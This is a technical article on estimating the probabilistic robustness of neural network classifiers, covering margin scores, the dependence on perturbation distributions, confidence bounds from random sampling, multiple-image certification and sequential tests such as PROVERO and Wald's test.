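# Statistical estimation of probabilistic robustness of neural network classifiers

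## Robustness as a probability

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier's label stays the same when its input changes at random. A classifier, here, is a trained neural network that assigns each input, most often an image, one label from a fixed list. Small changes to the input, such as sensor noise, a tilted camera or a typing error in a text, can switch the label. An engineer can estimate the probability by applying many random changes, running the network on each result and counting how often the label stays the same. The idea dates from about 2018. Adversarial robustness is a stricter standard, under which no allowed change may switch the label.

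### Class scores, norms and adversarial examples

For an input x the network computes one number per class, the class score zᵢ(x), and the highest score decides the label. Suppose a photograph scores 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". The label is "cat", and its nearest rival trails by 1.5. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, put that gap into a single quantity, the margin score. If j is the class that the network assigns to the original input, then

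s(x) = max over i ≠ j of [zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)],

which is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. For the cat photograph s is −1.5. If noise shifts "cat" to 3.0 and "dog" to 3.4, s becomes 0.4 and the label is now "dog". The prediction changes when s reaches 0 (an exact tie counts as a change).

Two norms are standard for measuring the size of a perturbation. Both treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel and colour channel. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one number by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 under both norms. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a 32×32 colour image by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 0.55, slightly larger than the single change, but an L∞ norm of 0.01, a fiftieth of the size. The radius ε is the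 largest size the tester allows under the chosen norm, and the perturbation set contains every perturbation up to that size.

An adversarial example is an input within the perturbation set whose predicted label differs from the label of the original input. Webb and colleagues take the original input's label to be the network's own prediction, while *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies the original input correctly.

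### Does a failure exist, and how probable is one?

A network has adversarial robustness at an image if the given perturbation set contains no adversarial example. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, treats whether such an example exists as a yes/no question, and the probability that a random perturbation produces one as a problem of statistical inference.

A network's accuracy can be much higher under random perturbations than under worst-case ones. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, by up to 30 degrees either way. A conventionally trained network labelled 92.62% of the unrotated images correctly, and 75.36% when each image was rotated by a random angle. Accuracy fell to 24.71% when they tried 31 evenly spaced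 angles on every image and counted it as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at all of them. The gap of about 50 points between the two rotation tests comes from images that the network mislabels at some angle in the range, which a single random rotation often misses.

Most robustness research had worked on existence. Three papers at conferences in 2019 took up the probability instead, and their reasons overlap without being the same. Webb and colleagues had two complaints about the yes/no question. Once somebody finds a counterexample, the answer "not robust" carries no information about how robust the network is. And where no counterexample exists, proving so costs too much for networks of practical size. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Such a network will almost certainly have some failing inputs, and it will probably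 be too large to verify anyway, yet the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. They added that most applications tolerate some level of risk, so that a failure probability below a threshold is enough. (They estimated the probability with multi-level splitting, a technique for very rare events.)

Random perturbations often come from ordinary sources, such as rounding data to fewer digits, preprocessing inputs or background noise in the environment, and an engineer may know roughly how that noise behaves. Worst-case analysis ignores this knowledge, so its answers are more cautious than necessary. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) takes the noise's behaviour into account and bounds the probability of robustness from the network's weights, without sampling.

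Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that the worst-case requirement is too strong when there is no attacker. Inputs equally close to the original need not be equally likely, and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable in practice. Their proposed probability, however, is over pairs of nearby inputs from the whole population rather than inputs near a single original. A pair passes if the two outputs differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. They gave an algorithm for checking this property but no experiments.

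Later work supports the complaint about uninformative answers. *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), where ε is a tolerated fraction of failures, not a radius, cites a finding for a well-trained image network on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. More than 90% of the regions around test images were unsafe at a radius of only 2/255, which is less than one percent of the brightness scale. A yes/no test that returns "no" for nearly every image does little to distinguish a good network from a bad one.

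None of the three papers offered the probability as a defence against attackers. Webb and colleagues conceded that where there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), the technical specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 makes a similar distinction between robustness to deliberate attack and robustness to unintended corruption of the data, such as blur, rain and changes in brightness.

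### The failure probability

The definition needs three ingredients: the network, the original input and a perturbation distribution, meaning the probability distribution of the random changes. Let q be the resulting probability density of the changed input x. The failure probability is

p = P(s(x) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] q(x) dx,

where the indicator 1[s(x) ≥ 0] equals 1 if the prediction has changed and 0 if it has not. The integral adds up all the probability that falls on failing inputs. Probabilistic robustness is 1 − p. Webb and colleagues introduced this integral, and it appears unaltered in recent work such as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026). Zhao gives it a frequency reading: if one went on applying independent random perturbations for ever, the fraction that changed the label would settle at p.

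Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a network of realistic size. Huang and colleagues studied the case in which all perturbations in the set are equally likely, so p is the fraction of the set's volume where the network fails. They proved that even deciding whether p is below a given threshold is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Sampling is a practical alternative because evaluating the indicator at one random point takes only a single run of the network.

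If a random perturbation within the allowed set changes the label, it is itself an adversarial example, so it proves that one exists. Finding an adversarial example reveals less about the failure probability p. Huang and colleagues showed that if the class scores vary continuously with the input, as they do in almost all networks, then any point where a wrong class scores strictly highest has a neighbourhood in which the network also fails. Under a uniform distribution, p is therefore above zero, but it may be far too small to detect with any feasible sample.

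### Three numbers that share the name "confidence"

Percentages close to 100 turn up in this literature with three different meanings, and authors have used the word "confidence" for all of them.

The most familiar is the classifier's own softmax score. The softmax function exponentiates each class score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the results add up to 1. The cat photograph above gets a softmax score of 81% for "cat". Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, call this number the "output confidence". It describes the network's response to one unperturbed input, and a score of 99% is compatible with a large or a tiny p.

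Probabilistic robustness can be expressed as the fraction of perturbations that cause the classifier to fail, p, or as its complement, 1 − p. For a given network, input and perturbation distribution, p is fixed, even if it is unknown.

The error level δ is the largest allowed probability that the sampling procedure gives a wrong answer because of an unrepresentative sample. The confidence level of the procedure is 1 − δ. For example, Zhang and colleagues want more than 99.9% confidence that fewer than 1% of the perturbed versions of an image fail. Here the threshold for the failure probability p is 1% and δ is 0.1%. If one repeated the procedure on fresh samples, it would wrongly certify a network whose p is above the threshold in at most about one run in a thousand. The 99.9% is not the share of perturbations that are harmless. Taking more samples can reduce δ but does not change p.

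In practice, demanding extreme confidence can reduce the number of certified images only slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network against random rescaling of the image by up to 30%, with a threshold of 5% for p. They could certify roughly 71% of the images at 90% confidence and 67% at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻³⁰. Readers may therefore learn very little from a high confidence level about how often the network fails.

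*PROVEN* (Weng et al.) invites this confusion by reporting certificates with "99.99% confidence". The figure is a lower bound on 1 − p, so it means that at most 0.01% of perturbations fail. The method takes no samples and has no δ. A sampled certificate with 99.99% confidence and a threshold of 1% allows up to 1% of perturbations to fail, which is 100 times as many.

### The distribution is part of the claim

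If a classifier labels a photograph correctly at every angle except those between 28 and 30 degrees clockwise, its failure probability depends entirely on how the angles are distributed. In the calculations below, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the normal distributions have mean zero.

| Distribution of the angle | Failure probability p |
|---|---|
| Uniform between −30° and 30° | 2/60 ≈ 3.3% |
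| Uniform between −90° and 90° | 2/180 ≈ 1.1% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10° | Φ(3.0) − Φ(2.8) ≈ 0.12% |
| Normal, standard deviation 5° | Φ(6.0) − Φ(5.6) ≈ 1 in 100 million |
| Uniform between −25° and 25° | 0 |
| Always 29° | 100% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Fixing the camera more firmly, so that the standard deviation drops from 10 degrees to 5, lowers p by a factor of more than 100,000 although the network has not improved at all. Widening the uniform range from 30 degrees to 90 also lowers p, because it adds safe angles and dilutes the failing ones. Adversarial robustness cannot behave like that: a larger perturbation set contains every adversarial example that the smaller one did. (Real networks are messier than the toy. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fooled their classifiers and found them scattered over the range, with safe angles in between.)

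Measurements on trained networks show the same dependence. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one CIFAR-10 network at one L∞ radius, 16/255, and varied only the distribution of perturbations within it. Averaged over the test images that the network labels correctly, the failure probability was 2.79% for uniform noise, 4.72% for Gaussian noise and 4.87% for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. It rose to 23.71% when they trained a distribution to cause mistakes within the same radius, using a mixture of seven Gaussians whose shape and weights depend on the image and its label. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that searches for adversarial examples directly, succeeded on every image.

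Wang and colleagues proved that those figures must come in this order. The lowest probabilistic robustness over a family of distributions cannot exceed the robustness under any one member or fall below adversarial robustness. If the family includes distributions that put all their weight on a single perturbation, the minimum equals adversarial robustness. The last row of the toy table is such a distribution. Their 23.71% is not a forecast for any real camera, and a still worse distribution may exist because the search covered only mixtures of a limited kind. But the result does weaken the case for uniform or Gaussian noise, which testers commonly pick because it is convenient. Wang and colleagues point out that evidence for the true distribution is often unavailable. A value of p reported without its distribution therefore does not describe the network's robustness, even approximately.

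### Semantic changes, text and noise

The random change can also be a transformation that keeps the meaning of a picture, such as rotation, translation, rescaling, blur, or a shift in colour or brightness. Zhang and colleagues work with these changes, which Zhao calls semantic. A car camera that shakes on a bumpy road produces rotated and blurred frames, and a small rotation that a human viewer hardly notices can be a very large change in the L2 or L∞ norm. The tester chooses a distribution over one or two parameters of the transformation, such as the angle of a rotation or the width of a blur. This choice matters as much as it does for noise. For one ImageNet network, with the same 5% threshold and the same confidence throughout, Zhang and colleagues could certify 86% of images against changes in colour saturation, 54% against rotation and 17% against blur.

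Text needs a different kind of perturbation distribution because numerical noise cannot be added directly to words. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) used three open-weight language models as classifiers, taking the first token each model generated as its label. They randomly changed the prompts by adding keyboard typos, look-alike Unicode characters and markup around the text, and separately by altering the layout of the prompt template. For each type of change, they used 200 examples per task and 200 random variants of each example. Because the possible variants are discrete, the integral for p becomes a sum of the probabilities of all strings that change the label. The perturbation distribution now includes which keys are mistyped and how many typos a prompt receives, so any report of p should state both.

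Additive noise remains the most common choice, but in high dimensions it behaves differently from what a two-dimensional picture suggests. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so Weng and colleagues capped the standard deviation of each pixel's noise at a third of the radius of an L∞ ball, intending to keep 99.7% of the noise inside. That percentage applies to each pixel separately. On the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits that they used, independent noise at the cap stays entirely inside the ball in only about 12% of draws (0.9973 to the power 784).

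Uniform noise does stay within the radius, but nearly all of its samples have about the same L2 length. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes independently by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the mean square of each change is ε²/3. The expected square of the L2 length is therefore 3,072 × ε²/3 = 1,024ε², which gives a typical length of 32ε. The standard deviation of the length is roughly a quarter of ε, so practically every draw has a length between 31ε and 33ε. The longest perturbation in the set, which changes every number by the full ε, has a length of about 55ε. Perturbations with a length of 5ε are also allowed, but uniform sampling will in practice never produce one.

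## Certificates from a fixed number of random samples

A tester can certify a classifier at one input by drawing a fixed number n of independent random perturbations and counting the failures, k. Each perturbation causes a failure with probability p. The observed rate k/n estimates p but can be too low by chance. The tester therefore computes an upper confidence bound, which falls below p with probability at most δ, and certifies the classifier at that input if the bound is no higher than the threshold θ.

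In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) treat networks in this way and assume only that the trials are independent. The tester needs no access to the weights, and the network may be randomized as long as no run uses information from an earlier one.

### From a count to a bound

Hoeffding's inequality is a common tool for this step. It holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1, whether or not they are yes/no outcomes. Here it limits the chance that the observed rate falls short of p by t or more:

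P(k/n ≤ p − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The Chernoff bound that Baluta and colleagues use requires independent yes/no trials, and p itself appears in it:

P(k/n ≤ p − t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2p)).

The smaller p is, the less likely the observed failure rate is to fall below it by a given amount. If no sample fails, the observed rate falls below p by p itself, so the probability of seeing no failures in n samples is at most exp(−np/2).

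The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, assumes independent yes/no trials that all have the same p. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, and no inequality is necessary. The upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) notes that the name "exact" is slightly misleading, because the true confidence is often higher than 1 − δ. For k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives the zero-failure rule that p is certified to be below θ if n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − θ) samples produce no failures. If p were 1%, each perturbation would leave the label unchanged with probability 0.99, and 688 in a row would do so with probability 0.99⁶⁸⁸, just under 0.001.

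The table compares the sample counts at δ = 0.001 when none of the samples fails.

| Bound | Assumption about the trials | Samples for p below 1% | Samples for p below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent, values between 0 and 1 | 34,539 | 3.5 trillion |
| Chernoff | Independent, yes/no | 1,382 | 13.8 million |
| Clopper–Pearson | Independent, yes/no, same p | 688 | 6.9 million |

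The zero-failure rule needs few samples but can reject acceptable networks. If the true p is 0.1%, ten times better than required, the probability of seeing no failures in 688 samples is only about 50%, so the tester rejects the network about half the time. A plan that allows one failure takes 920 samples. With about 2,400 samples, the exact bound allows ten failures, and this network almost always passes because it fails 2.4 times on average. The tester has to choose the plan before starting. Adding samples after a failure, or stopping once the bound looks good enough, can push the error above δ unless the test corrects for it, as sequential tests do.

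### Why Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful near zero

Hoeffding's inequality ignores p, so it has to hold even for a fair coin, where the variance of a yes/no trial, p(1 − p), is 0.25. When p is 1%, the variance is only 0.0099, so the inequality allows for much more scatter than a rare failure can produce. At p = 1%, the chance of 688 runs without a failure is 0.1%, but Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of exp(−2 × 688 × 0.01²), or 87%, which is too loose to be useful.

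The waste grows as the threshold θ shrinks. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to 1/√n, so a threshold ten times lower requires a hundred times as many samples. The exact bound after a run with no failures is roughly proportional to 1/n, so it requires only ten times as many. Hoeffding's bound therefore requires about 1/(2θ) times as many samples as the exact bound, which is 50 times as many at a threshold of 1% and 500,000 times as many at one in a million.

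Hoeffding's inequality and the exact interval differ only modestly for probabilities near one half. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares them for statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of an event in a system by simulating the system at random. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs to estimate a probability to within 0.01 either way at 95% confidence, while the exact interval requires at most 9,701. Budde and colleagues advise against using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate probabilities. Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities use the variance, which the tester does not know. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that Bennett's inequality is worse than Hoeffding's if the tester assumes the largest possible variance, 0.25, and Bernstein's is looser still.

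The Chernoff bound can lose its advantage in the same way. Baluta and colleagues calculated the cost of testing a threshold of 10% with a tolerance η of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, by estimating p to within η/2. They arrived at more than 55 million samples, or over 1,083 hours on a graphics processor at 70.9 milliseconds per run. Their formula, 12 ln(1/δ)/η², has to hold for every p up to 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same precision with about 10.6 million samples, so the 55 million overstates what a fixed-sample test costs. (They offered the figure as a reason to use cheaper tests.)

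### Why the size of the input does not matter

None of these formulas contains the number of pixels or weights, because each trial produces a single bit. For equal p, the bits from a small digit classifier have the same distribution as the bits from a very large network on ImageNet. For the same reason, opinion pollsters can question about as many people in a large country as in a small one. Checking a grid of perturbations is infeasible, since a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ combinations even with only two values per pixel.

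Only the number of runs is independent of dimension. A larger network takes longer per run, and p itself may be quite different in a higher dimension. A sample of 688 is enough only because the tester asks how common failures are and does not try to locate them.

### What one certificate means

Suppose that 688 random perturbations of a photograph all leave its label unchanged. The certificate means that if the failure probability at this photograph, under this perturbation distribution, were 1% or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.1%.

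This is weaker than "there is a 99.9% chance that p is below 1%". The error level δ limits how often a bad case passes, but not what share of the passes are bad. If a tester ran the procedure on 10,000 images that all had a failure probability of exactly 1%, about ten would pass, and all of their certificates would be false. To turn the confidence level into a probability that p is below 1%, the tester would have to say beforehand how plausible the various values of p are.

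A clean run also gives no evidence that p is above zero. The 2026 paper *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to the probability that a language model produces harmful output. A set of samples with no harmful output gave a trivial lower bound of zero. For the photograph, 688 clean samples are compatible with both p = 0 and p = 0.9%. The perturbation set may still contain an adversarial example, and the samples guarantee nothing about a different perturbation distribution or the next photograph.

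### Certifying many images

Benchmarks usually have thousands of test images. If a tester runs 10,000 tests with δ = 0.001 each, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, and the confidence that all the certificates are correct may be close to zero.

The standard correction uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several errors happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each test has an error level δ of 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁷, the probability of any false certificate among all 10,000 is at most 0.001. The zero-failure rule then requires ln(10⁻⁷)/ln(0.99), or 1,604 samples per image instead of 688. Making the error level 10,000 times stricter multiplies the number of samples by only 2.3 because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. The whole test set takes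 about 16 million runs of the network rather than 7 million.

The union bound does not require the tests to be independent, so a tester may reuse one set of random perturbations for every image. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that if the tests are independent, each of the m tests can use a slightly lower confidence, (1 − δ)^(1/m). They add that this gain vanishes when δ is small or m is large, and here the required number of samples is still 1,604.

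Whether to correct for multiple certificates depends on the claim. A report that 8,000 of 10,000 images passed can tolerate ten errors, which change the figure by 0.1 percentage points. An engineer who relies on each certificate individually needs the correction, which loosens each bound only slightly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which concerns tampering with training data, uses Clopper–Pearson bounds and splits the allowed error probability across its full test set. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the union bound across the classes of a single prediction, with either Hoeffding or Clopper–Pearson intervals.

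### The bounds in current tools

The exact bound is the better choice for a yes/no count, but many tools use other methods. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers and found eight checkers that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five used a method with a valid guarantee, and three of them used Hoeffding's inequality. The other three checkers relied on approximations such as the textbook interval, k/n plus or minus a multiple of the estimated standard error. That interval is especially dangerous for robust classifiers, because when no sample fails, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only p = 0, even with only ten samples.

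SAVER, a Python toolbox, uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It covers the whole distribution of a sampled quantity rather than a single rate. Let F(y) be the probability that the quantity is at most y, and F̂(y) the share of samples at or below y. Then

P(max over y of |F̂(y) − F(y)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

For a classifier, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, take the quantity to be the signed distance from the class scores to the boundary of the region where the correct class wins. We can then use one set of samples to estimate both how often the scores cross that boundary and how often they come within any given distance of it. A tester who only wants to know about crossings doesn't benefit from this generality, and needs as many samples as a two-sided Hoeffding bound requires.

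One SAVER experiment tested a network on a single handwritten 7, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 added to every pixel. The requirement was a 99% probability of the correct label, at 99.9% confidence. The DKW inequality with t = 0.01 needed 38,005 samples. SAVER's alternative, scenario optimisation, uses the largest signed distance in the sample as its bound and needed 1,251. The network did not meet the requirement. For a 99.9% requirement on another small network, the two methods needed 3,800,452 and 12,510 samples. Both methods use more samples than necessary. For the 99% requirement, the largest of n independent samples is below the 99th percentile only if all n are, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 0.1% at n = 688, so 688 samples are enough for the scenario method too. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network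 Verification* (2025) uses this calculation in a method that works from the network's weights, whereas *SimCert* (2026) starts from Hoeffding's inequality.

A bound can be loose for reasons other than the statistical correction. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports DKW-based bounds on how often perturbations flip the labels of image classifiers. The bounds averaged 26.8%, while the observed flip rate was 5.4%. Without the DKW correction, the average was still 22.9%, so most of the excess comes from an earlier step, which counts every sufficiently large change in the class scores as a possible flip, whatever its direction.

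Two papers from 2026 still base their guarantees on Hoeffding's inequality. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how often an agent with memory picks an undesired action, such as steering into an obstacle. In their worked example, a margin of two percentage points requires a little over 10,000 samples. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the margin because they use Hoeffding's inequality. With the exact bound, it would grow roughly with the inverse of the margin when violations are rare. They acknowledge that very rare violations require very large samples, but attribute this to the inherent complexity of the counting problem.

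*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes sampled certificates as evidence for regulators. It builds on gRoMA, a tool that computes a robustness score for each of many images, averages the scores and bounds the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality. The scores are fractions rather than yes/no outcomes, so the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to them directly. The original experiments, in *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), used 100 images per CIFAR-10 class and allowed an error of five percentage points. If the scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the chance of a larger overestimate is at most 61%. *gRoMA* reported a chance below 0.16% for every class by assuming that the scores stay within five standard deviations, a range estimated from the scores themselves. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that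 the scores cannot leave, and an estimated range does not guarantee this, so the small percentages depend on the scores being close to normally distributed.

Levy and Perl take their example threshold from aviation, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and ask for 99% confidence. They write that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the result. Even if every image had a perfect score, the required sample would be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to process at a million images per second. If each trial were instead a fresh image with one random perturbation and a yes/no outcome, the zero-failure rule would require 4.6 billion trials. These would take 77 minutes at the same speed, but they would require 4.6 billion independent images.

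## Sequential tests that stop early

A tester who fixes the sample size in advance often draws more samples than necessary. If 200 of the first 300 perturbations change the label, the failure probability p is clearly above 1%, and the tester could skip the remaining 388. A sequential test avoids the extra samples by deciding during sampling whether to stop.

Under the zero-failure rule, a network's first failure rules out certification, so the tester can stop and reject it there without making a false certificate more likely. Stopping early to certify is harder, because it gives a bad network several chances to pass.

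### Why repeated looks break the guarantee

Suppose the threshold θ is 1%, the error level δ is 0.1%, and the network's p is exactly 1%. Under the exact binomial bound, a tester can certify the network after 688 samples with no failures, after 920 with at most one, or after 1,119 with at most two. If the tester commits to one of these plans beforehand, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. If the tester instead tries the plans in order until one yields a certificate, the chance is 0.10% after the first look, 0.17% after the second and 0.22% after the third, and it keeps rising with each further look.

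If a test based on Hoeffding's inequality can check its results an unlimited number of times, it is certain to eventually issue a false certificate for a network exactly at the threshold. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, proved that a random walk without drift eventually crosses any boundary proportional to √n. For this network, the number of failures minus its expected value is such a walk, and Hoeffding's inequality gives such a boundary. They also simulated 1,000 unbiased walks against the Hoeffding boundary for δ = 5%, and about a quarter crossed it within 100,000 steps.

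This practice is also common outside robustness testing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of systems built from AI agents, describes teams that watch a dashboard and release once the number looks good enough.

### Two repairs

The simpler fix is to divide δ among the planned looks. By the union bound, ten looks with an error level of δ/10 each have a total error of at most δ. At a threshold of 1% and δ = 0.1%, a clean run must then last 917 samples instead of 688. A tester can check the results after each of a million samples by using an error level of 10⁻⁹ per look, and a clean run must then last 2,062 samples. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves the Hoeffding version. With T possible looks, the margin after n samples becomes √(ln(T/δ)/(2n)), and the tester may stop for any reason. For a million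 looks at δ = 0.1%, this margin is √3 times the ordinary one.

The allowed error δ can also be split unequally among the looks. If the look after sample n gets a share of δ/(2n²), the shares add up to less than δ however long the test runs. The drawback is that the margin becomes wider relative to Hoeffding's as n grows.

The union bound is wasteful here because neighbouring looks use almost the same data. The second repair is a single bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. Zhao and colleagues' adaptive Hoeffding inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed failure rate never falls below p by more than

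t(n) = √( [0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(12/δ)/1.8] / n ).

The first term in the brackets widens the margin to allow unlimited looks. It is a logarithm of a logarithm, so it hardly grows as samples accumulate. After 10,000 samples at δ = 0.1%, the ordinary Hoeffding margin is 1.9 percentage points, the adaptive margin is 2.8, and the margin using shares of δ/(2n²) is 3.6. At a million samples, the adaptive margin is only about one and a half times Hoeffding's.

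The adaptive inequality can't be tightened much without further assumptions. Zhao and colleagues showed that for any smooth boundary that grows more slowly than √(½ n ln ln n), there is a distribution whose samples will certainly cross it. When they halved their own boundary in an experiment, the test ran about four times as fast, but its accuracy fell below the required 95%. However, those trials were close to fair coin tosses, and for rare failures the adaptive inequality is as wasteful as Hoeffding's.

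### How PROVERO decides

PROVERO, the tool of Baluta and colleagues, takes the first repair and combines it with a search. It returns "Yes" or "No" to the question whether p is at most θ, and its soundness definition has two parts:

P(it returns "Yes") ≥ 1 − δ whenever p ≤ θ,

P(it returns "No") ≥ 1 − δ whenever p > θ + η.

Neither line applies when p is between θ and θ + η, where either answer is acceptable. A "Yes" is therefore evidence only against p being above θ + η.

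The building block is a routine called TESTER. It takes two probabilities θ₁ < θ₂ and uses a single set of samples to tell p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂. Somewhere between the two lies a cut-off c. If the observed failure rate is at most c, TESTER answers "Yes", otherwise "No". By the Chernoff bounds, a network with p = θ₁ gets a wrong "No" with probability at most exp(−N(c − θ₁)²/(3θ₁)), and one with p = θ₂ gets a wrong "Yes" with probability at most exp(−N(θ₂ − c)²/(2θ₂)). The best cut-off makes the two bounds equal. Setting them to δ and solving for the number of samples gives

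N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ).

The squared gap in the denominator dominates the cost. A direct call on (θ, θ + η) settles the question but can be very expensive when η is small, so PROVERO first tries wider intervals:

1. It tests a proving interval that ends at θ, beginning with (0, θ). A "Yes" here excludes p above θ, and PROVERO stops with "Yes".
2. It tests a refuting interval that starts at θ + η, beginning with (θ + η, 1). A "No" here excludes p up to θ + η, and PROVERO stops with "No".
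3. If neither test ends the search, it halves both intervals by moving their outer ends inwards, and repeats the two steps with fresh samples.
4. Once an interval is no wider than η, PROVERO stops testing on that side. When both sides have reached that point, it calls TESTER on (θ, θ + η) and returns the result.

The soundness proof needs only the union bound. Halving produces at most 1 + log₂(θ/η) proving intervals and 1 + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η) refuting ones (a negative logarithm counts as zero). Adding one final call gives a maximum of m calls, and PROVERO runs each at an error level of δ/m. It can return a wrong answer only if the call on which it stops was wrong, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most m × δ/m = δ. TESTER guarantees nothing when p lies inside the interval being tested, but the bound still holds because an answer can be false only if p lies beyond one of the interval's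 ends.

The published experiments never used the proving intervals, because they all set θ ≤ η, which makes the first proving interval too narrow to test. Every "Yes" therefore came from the final call and excluded only p above θ + η. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, that bound is 0.0011, eleven times the threshold θ. The final call in that setting allows up to ten failures in 29,564 samples, so a network with p = 0.0003, three times the threshold, passes about 72% of the time. The soundness definition permits this, but a reader who sees "θ = 0.0001" next to a "Yes" could easily conclude that p is at most 0.0001.

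### Where PROVERO's samples go

Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO used 687 times fewer samples than estimation in this setting, with δ = 0.01, on a benchmark of 33 handwritten-digit classifiers. The following is a recalculation from their formulas.

The total m is about 12.96, so each call has an error level of about 0.00077. The first refuting interval, (0.0011, 1), takes only 16 samples. After each halving, the next test takes two to three times as many samples, and the tenth takes about 34,600, more than the final call. The ten refuting tests take about 53,560 samples together and the final call takes 29,564, for a total of 83,120. The reported median is 83,121, so in the typical run all ten refuting tests were inconclusive and the final call decided the result. The same calculation with θ = η = 0.01 gives 20,753, exactly the count reported for PixelDP, a network that adds random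 noise as it runs.

The 687-fold saving compares an average of 80,424 samples with a baseline of 55.3 million, which comes from the previous section's loose Chernoff estimate. Other methods are stronger baselines.

| Method, for θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 | Samples |
|---|---|
| Chernoff estimate to within η/2, the published baseline | 55.3 million |
| Hoeffding estimate to within η/2 | 10.6 million |
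| PROVERO, ten refuting tests and the final call | 83,120 |
| One direct TESTER call on (θ, θ + η) | 18,996 |
| Exact binomial test, up to four failures allowed | about 10,550 |
| Wald's sequential test, if nothing fails | 4,603 |

The halving made the typical run more than four times as long as a single call to PROVERO's subroutine. Most of the saving over the baseline comes from testing a threshold instead of estimating p, and from Chernoff bounds that account for how small the threshold is. The search does not help when p is low, the case where a tester hopes to issue a certificate.

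Abraham Wald published the test in the last row in 1945. It compares how well the data fit p = θ + η and p = θ. After n samples with k failures, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

R = ((θ + η)/θ)ᵏ × ((1 − θ − η)/(1 − θ))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The tester stops with "Yes" when R falls to δ and with "No" when it reaches 1/δ. Here each unchanged label lowers R by about 0.1%, and each failure multiplies it by 11, which takes roughly 2,400 more samples without a failure to undo. The test is slowest when p is in between, around 0.04%, where it averages roughly 11,000 samples, about as many as the exact test always takes. Baluta and colleagues cite Wald and call PROVERO similar to a sequential sampling plan, but they compare its sample counts only with those of the estimate.

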